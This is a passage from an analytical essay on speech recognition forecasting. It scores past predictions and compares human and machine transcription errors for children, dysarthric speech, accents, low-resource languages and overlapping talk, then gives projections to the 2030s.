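| Speech researchers, 2003: by 2030 | Survey | 14 years too late |
| Speech researchers, 2009: by 2035 | Survey | 19 years too late |
| Davis, 2012: most tasks level off well below people | Impressions of several fields | Wrong for several recognition tests by 2016 |
| Moore, 2012: conversational error settles at 20–50% | Slowing error trend | False by 2015 |
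| Speech researchers, 2015: average transcriber matched by 2030 | Survey | 14 years too late |
| Clark, 2014: rapid improvement soon | Analogy with images | Right direction, no date |
| Brundage, 2017: 60% chance of "essentially solved" that year | One expert's optimism | False |

Judgement produced both the best dated forecast and one of the worst, in answers to the same question at the same workshop. The better answer, from 1997, was wrong by four years on a wait of 19, which is a good result. A curve through the Switchboard results up to 2000 did worse, giving 2003 or 2007. But nobody in 2009 had a reason to prefer the 1997 answer to the newer one, so the accuracy of the 1997 answer may have been luck.

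Extrapolating trends worked well over short periods. The reconstructed forecasts for handwritten digits and Chinese characters were within about a year on the most favourable data, and Brundage's forecasts of overall Atari scores held. But people who reconstruct forecasts already know which tests turned out to matter, an advantage that the published forecasters lacked. Reading the speech trend at the time, Fortner and Moore both inferred a floor on error rates that did not exist.

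Some hardware forecasts were too early and others too late. Kurzweil expected people to talk to computers long before they did, while Moravec's figure for the whole brain would have put human-level transcription too late. Data provided a useful warning in Brundage's case, but later programs fell within the range given by Moore's calculation from 2003 largely by coincidence.

Some of these forecasts were plainly wrong. The 20% floor, for example, is incorrect under any definition of conversational speech that includes Switchboard. In other cases, how the target was defined was a bigger problem than the date. The forecast about the average transcriber was either too late or too early, depending on the recordings used, and the forecasts about dictation and airline bookings were really about what people would choose to use. The next round of Moore's survey is due in 2027, and its answers would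 be much easier to score if the statement specified the recordings and how the transcribers should work.

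## Which gaps remain, and how soon might they close?

Programs still make more errors than people on some ordinary recordings. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared automatic transcripts of American religious radio with human ones and found a word error rate (WER) of 5.14%. When a second person independently transcribed a sample of the clips, the two human versions differed by only 2.57%. The paper calls the gap modest, and it is small in percentage points, but the program's error rate was twice the human rate.

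The gap is probably wider for young children, people with severe speech disorders and groups talking at once. Most studies of such speech test only programs, not human listeners, so it is hard to say how much wider.

### Children

In *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, Huisman (2026) asked 20 adults to transcribe 40 short clips of Dutch children aged 7 to 11. The adults had a word error rate (WER) of 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for a Google program built for telephone speech and 18.5% for a research program. Neither program's WER differed significantly from the adults'. Parents and carers did no better than the other listeners.

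The adults heard each clip only once, as they would in conversation. In a pilot, one listener's WER fell from 20.4% after one hearing to 13.7% after up to three. That was close to the Google program's score, but the listener had already done the test once. Huisman also left out clips that background noise obscured. Dutch programs make notably more errors on another collection of children's speech, according to *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026). So the result, from a small bachelor's thesis, suggests rough parity only on clear speech from school-age children.

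Speech recognition programs make many more errors with younger children than with older ones. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) gives Whisper's word error rate (WER) as 84.6% for kindergarten pupils, 37.5% for first-graders and 18.7% for fifth-graders. The setting also matters. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) brings together results in which WER for children was 15% to 18% in preschools but 21% to 111% in American homes, where it was highest for the youngest children.

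A 2026 competition shows how much training on children's speech can help. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz report in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* that entrants could train their programs on about 515 hours of transcribed recordings. The winning program had a WER of 19.4%, less than half Whisper's on the same test. The leading programs reached about 8% for older pupils, but the winner's WER was about 48% in noisy classrooms. The organisers note that classrooms are difficult for people too but give no human score, so we can't tell how much of the 48% a teacher would also get wrong.

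### Speech disorders

Many people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or a past stroke have dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used in speaking. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and a factor of five for other speech. Those figures imply that the error rate halved every nine and a half years for dysarthric speech and every six and a half for other speech. The ratio of the dysarthric error rate to the other therefore grew by two-thirds over the period.

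Zheng and colleagues blame a shortage of recordings. Throughout those years, the largest suitable public collection in English had 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, has since recorded hundreds more. In its 2025 contest, entrants trained their programs on part of a collection of about 415 hours. The best program had a WER of 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for a version of Whisper without that training.

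This halving took one contest instead of nine and a half years, but that was because of the new recordings rather than a year of general progress. The scoring was also lenient. The organisers prepared two reference transcripts, one with hesitations and one without, and used whichever gave the program the lower error. They also capped the error on any recording at 100%. About three-quarters of the test speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, whose speech is often easier to recognise than that of people with other conditions.

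Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced that the second contest would cover more varied speech and include live transcription. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) report a character error rate of 7.8% for their best entry, compared with 15.3% for the official baseline. The entry's word error rate was 11.7%, higher than the 8.1% of the year before. The two contests can't show whether programs got better or worse, because only 13 of the 193 speakers in the new hidden tests had Parkinson's disease.

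Nguyen and colleagues also grouped new speakers by how badly an untrained Whisper model transcribed them, then measured how much training on disordered speech helped a different program. These results are for sentences that were not in the training data.

| Whisper's CER for the speaker | CER before training | CER after training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5–15% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15–30% | 17.0% | 10.9% |
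| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Training cut errors by the largest proportion in the last group, but that group's error rate was still 16 times that of the first. Tests that reuse sentences from training hide much of this difficulty. With new speakers, the trained program's CER was 2.6% on sentences used in training and 6.4% on others. The untrained program did worse on the training sentences than on the others, so they were not easier to begin with.

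How accurately machines recognise dysarthric speech depends on what people say as well as how clearly they can say it. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) found a word error rate of 7.9% for speakers with severe dysarthria on the easiest type of prompt and 30.5% when they spoke spontaneously.

Few of these studies include human listeners, and in those that do, the results depend greatly on who is listening. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Czech teenager who has severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe. Whisper large-v3 got no words right. The researchers trained a much smaller version of Whisper on about 27 hours of the teenager's speech, then compared it with people on 25 recordings of one to three words.

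| Listener | CER |
|---|---|
| Eight strangers, average | 118% |
| Four assistants, average | 71% |
| Trained program | 57% |
| Best assistant | 42% |

When both had only the sound to go on, the program beat three of the four assistants who knew the teenage speaker. The fourth had helped to build the dataset, and was therefore used to hearing the speaker without seeing them and had a good idea of what the recordings might contain. In daily life, all the assistants can also watch the speaker's lips and ask for a repeat.

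Another single-patient study, *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria*, supports the same conclusion. A program built for the patient recognised 73% of target words, while 12 rehabilitation professionals averaged 57%. The professionals judged 26 recordings and the program 936, so they did not take quite the same test. One professional also scored 73%.

A general program with no training on the speaker is less dependable. In a pilot for *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, Whisper did better than most lay listeners on one patient but worse than all of them on another patient's sentences. The listeners were not native English speakers, so the comparison probably favoured Whisper.

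### Accents and dialects

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning from more speech is enough to make newer programs recognise accents more equally, as some researchers expect. It covered 16 programs released between 2021 and 2025. On each of eight sets of recordings, it compared the error rate for a standard American or southern British accent with the rate for the accent with the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

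The gap narrowed significantly on only two of the eight sets. On one of them, it widened again with the latest releases, and the newest program's gap was back at the four-year average. Metzger and colleagues argue that developers don't notice such setbacks because they rarely look for them. The developers considered the range of accents in only 12 of their 61 published evaluations.

Their method compares programs in order of release, which partly overstates the problem for anyone free to choose a program. The largest setback, 65 percentage points on one set, came when Meta's MMS followed a version of Whisper. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and a user who cared about accented English could have kept using Whisper. For forecasting, it is more useful to track the lowest error rate so far on each accent, which cannot rise. Even so, on the other set where the gap had narrowed,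 the program that was best at Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points.

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) supports the main finding with newly recorded conversations in 14 English accents. Even programs that did well on average showed a large gap between the accents they handled best and worst.

These studies compare a program's errors across accents but don't test people. Listeners also find unfamiliar accents harder to understand, so part of the gap might appear in human transcripts.

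### Languages with few recordings

General speech recognition programs barely work for many languages. In *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (Madden, 2025), Whisper Large had a WER of 89% on Patois, an English-based creole. After training on 20 hours of Patois, the much smaller Whisper Tiny had a WER of 79% and Whisper Medium had one of 40%. With 40 hours, Whisper Medium reached 30%.

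In other languages, the same amount of data can give very different results. According to *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), Whisper's word error rate on Swahili fell from 51% with one hour of training speech to 17% with 400 hours. For Ewe, a West African language, it was still above 30% after 100 hours.

Error rates can differ widely even for the same language and amount of training data. In that study, Whisper's WER on Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, was 32% after 200 hours of training. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (Akera, Nafula and colleagues, 2025) reported 9.8% with the same number of hours. Its recordings had one speaker at a time and little background noise, which may explain much of the difference. A forecaster who knows only the language and the number of hours could be wrong about the current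 error rate by a factor of three, even before projecting a trend.

Bad transcripts are another obstacle. When Akera and colleagues trained Whisper on 270 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, its average WER was 30%. They blamed faulty or unclear reference transcripts for 39% of the recordings with a WER of 40% or more. This share is uncertain because their automatic check also flagged any very short transcript on which the program did badly, even if the transcript was correct. But wrong references do keep the measured error rate from falling below a certain level, and more transcripts of the same quality may not help much.

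### Several people talking at once

*The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026) reports how well teams transcribed conversations recorded from the position of someone wearing smart glasses. The measure was a character error rate that also penalised attributing one person's words to another. In conversations between two people, the average rate rose from 8.6% when at most 5% of the speech overlapped to 14.2% when more than 15% did. The rise was steeper in meetings.

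The evidence comparing programs with people is a description, not a score. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports that when two people talk over each other, programs often transcribe only the louder one, while human annotators typically get both right. Annotators can also use the surrounding conversation to identify a short remark that would be unintelligible on its own.

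### Words that nobody said

Word error rate (WER) counts an invented word much like a missing one, though invented words are harder to spot. In the children's competition, a program transcribed a child's "firetruck" as "why do not you wear", which is a WER of 500%.

Whisper seems particularly prone to inventing words when the speakers are very young. In the kindergarten recordings, it inserted 47.4 words for every 100 the children spoke, compared with 12.4 for wav2vec 2.0. By first grade, the figures were about 10 and 9. Not every inserted word is an invention, since splitting one word into two also adds a word. But Whisper inserted so many words in the kindergarten recordings that its total error rate there was higher than that of wav2vec 2.0, although it was more accurate for every older grade.

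Programs can also get stuck repeating the same text. Akera and colleagues identified repetition as the main fault in 96 badly transcribed Kikuyu recordings, or 1.4% of the whole test. Repetition hardly changes the average, but it can severely damage a single transcript. The worst recording had a WER of 573%.

People more often leave words out. Huisman's listeners omitted far more words than either program did, as Microsoft's transcribers had with telephone calls. But when people can hardly understand a speaker, they also write down things that nobody said. The strangers who listened to the Czech teenager had a character error rate of 118%, so they must have added a lot of text.

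A substitution can be just as misleading. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "how do you spell exercise". One program returned "how do you feel exercise", which loses the meaning with one wrong word, while another returned "how to spell exercise", which keeps the meaning but has twice the WER. They scored meaning separately, using a formula fitted to human ratings. Across the contest entries, this score agreed closely with WER, so WER is a reasonable guide to which program is better overall, even though it can mislead on a single sentence.

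Developers can reduce invented text by making a program return nothing when its confidence is low. Nadrchal and colleagues discarded any transcript whose average probability fell below a threshold, and made the program much less likely to output words outside a Czech vocabulary list. But the program then sometimes returns nothing when someone has spoken.

### Faces and old documents

There is less evidence on how people and programs compare on difficult faces. People were still better than programs at recognising faces in video in 2014, but programs have improved so much since then that this is weak evidence about surveillance images today. NIST's results on ageing and poor images don't include human scores for comparison. Identical twins may remain hard to tell apart however accurate programs become on strangers, because twins' faces differ so little.

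A low average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. In 2019 NIST found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the program. People also tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they see less often. Researchers would have to test people and programs on the same pairs of faces to say which is fairer.

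On old English handwriting, the best word error rate in 2024 was 3.5% under lenient scoring, with no human baseline. Rare scripts, like languages with few recordings, lack training data, because someone who can read the script has to transcribe the pages. Damage also puts a lower limit on the error rate, since neither an archivist nor a program can read a word lost to a hole. The archivist can mark a gap, but a language model may supply a word that fits the sentence.

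### Three projections

These projections estimate when programs might reach a chosen error rate. None of them gives a date for matching people, because nobody has measured how well people perform on the tests.

The Kinyarwanda results are the best suited to this because they cover a wide range of data.

| Hours of training speech | WER |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 9.8% |
| 500 | 8.2% |
| 1,400 | 7.1% |

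A power law through the first and last results has an exponent of −0.17 and passes within 0.3 percentage points of the other two. On that curve, the error rate reaches 5% at about 12,000 hours of data. A straight line against the logarithm of the hours reaches 5% at about 5,300 hours, and a power law with an error floor of 3% reaches it at about 26,000. If the floor is 5% or more, no amount of data is enough.

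If the collection doubles every year at best, or every 28 months at worst, as training collections for English did between 2000 and 2015, the program will reach 5% between 2027 and 2035.

For Jamaican Patois, the target is a WER of 10%. Whisper Medium reached 30% with 40 hours of data. *TRIDENT* (2025) quotes a formula fitted to Madden's results, in which error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.269. At that rate, reaching the target would take about 2,400 hours. But Whisper Medium's own error fell faster between 20 and 40 hours, with an exponent of about −0.42, and at that rate it would take about 560 hours. With the same two growth rates, the target would be reached between 2029 and 2039. This projection is much weaker than the first, because the measurements cover only a doubling of the data, while the longer extrapolation assumes about 60 times as much.

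The third estimate is based on time instead of data. If error on the 2025 dysarthria test halves every nine and a half years, as the lowest error rates for such speech did between 2008 and 2023, it will fall from 8.1% to 4% in about 2035. If it halves as fast as error on other speech did, it will reach 4% in about 2032. The new recordings could bring the date forward, since using them halved the error within one contest, but entrants have already used many of them.

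| Test | Target WER | Assumption | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5% | 4 to 18 times as much data | 2027–2035 |
| Jamaican Patois | 10% | 14 to 60 times as much data | 2029–2039 |
| Dysarthric speech, mostly Parkinson's disease | 4% | Error halves every 6.5 to 9.5 years | 2032–2035 |

The first two ranges depend mostly on how quickly someone collects recordings. Assuming smooth growth may be wrong, as it was for Whisper. A funder could shorten the wait for Kinyarwanda by paying for several thousand hours of speech.

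### Would more computing help?

For these languages and speakers, a lack of computing power rarely holds developers back. Akera and colleagues trained on all 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda in 21 hours on one graphics processor. If training time grew in proportion to the data, 26,000 hours of speech would take about 16 days. Flasterstein and colleagues estimate that the best entries in the children's competition cost between $50 and $250 to train. They think the most direct way to improve is to record or transcribe more speech from younger children, certain dialects and noisy rooms.

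More computing helps when it allows a larger network. With 40 hours of Patois, Whisper Tiny had a WER of 70% and Whisper Medium 30%. TRIDENT concludes from the fitted formula that adding data reduces errors more than enlarging the model, but the exponents are almost equal, at −0.269 for data and −0.255 for model size. Doubling the data removes 17% of the errors and doubling the model removes 16%. In practice, enlarging the model is easier, because a developer can download a larger one but would need someone to collect more Patois recordings.

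Live systems must also respond quickly, sometimes on limited hardware, which is partly why Nadrchal and colleagues chose a small version of Whisper. This constraint seems to be easing, since Nguyen and colleagues ran large models live on ordinary processors, with a character error rate of about 8% and typical delays of around half a second.

Nadrchal and colleagues concluded that reducing the error much further would require information beyond the sound of each remark, such as the earlier conversation or a view of the speaker's face. More recordings or computing power would not supply that context. A program must also be able to use it. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), researchers gave models clinical details about each speaker and then substituted wrong ones. One trained model did equally well with either, and another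 gained slightly from the correct details in only two of the conditions tested.

### Will general-purpose models close the gaps anyway?

The optimistic view is that these gaps will close as a side effect of building larger models that handle text, images and sound together. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports a word error rate of 2.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had not trained specifically for transcription, compared with 2.3% for the best specialised program and 4.2% for Whisper large-v3. General models had already overtaken specialised programs on historical handwriting in 2024. They have also been trained on far more text than any speech program, so they should be better at inferring unclear words from context.

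The gaps may persist because a better average need not mean better results for speakers who are rare in the training data. On the 2025 dysarthria test, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 22.8%, while its predecessor, trained on far less speech, had 17.8%. Radford and colleagues had already found diminishing returns across languages. Increasing the training speech from 54,000 hours to 680,000 cut the multilingual error rate by only a further 7 percentage points, though they thought larger models and longer training might do better. In the smart-glasses contest, a general model answered 70% of questions about two-person conversations correctly, compared with 89% for the winning team.

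Much of this evidence comes from models smaller than the leading general-purpose ones. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 programs, but none was among the largest general-purpose models, so the flat trend they found doesn't show how well those models will handle accents. A low error rate on a general benchmark also doesn't show how well Gemini transcribes a four-year-old or a person with severe dysarthria.

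General training reduces the amount of scarce data that a program needs, so the two views are easier to reconcile than they look. Whisper's WER on Kinyarwanda was 44% with no extra training and 12.5% after training on 50 hours of recordings, whereas Deep Speech 2 needed nearly 12,000 hours to learn English from scratch. The scarce recordings still mattered, though, because one hour of them did not improve Whisper's WER.

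If that pattern holds, the gaps should close first where people can easily supply recordings. Accented English is a good candidate, because millions of people speak it and much of their speech is already online. Young children's speech is harder, because privacy limits what researchers can collect and transcribing it takes skill. People with severe dysarthria may have to wait longest, because their speech varies so much from person to person. The Czech teenager recorded 137 sessions, at about three a week, and the resulting program still got more than half the characters wrong on short isolated remarks.
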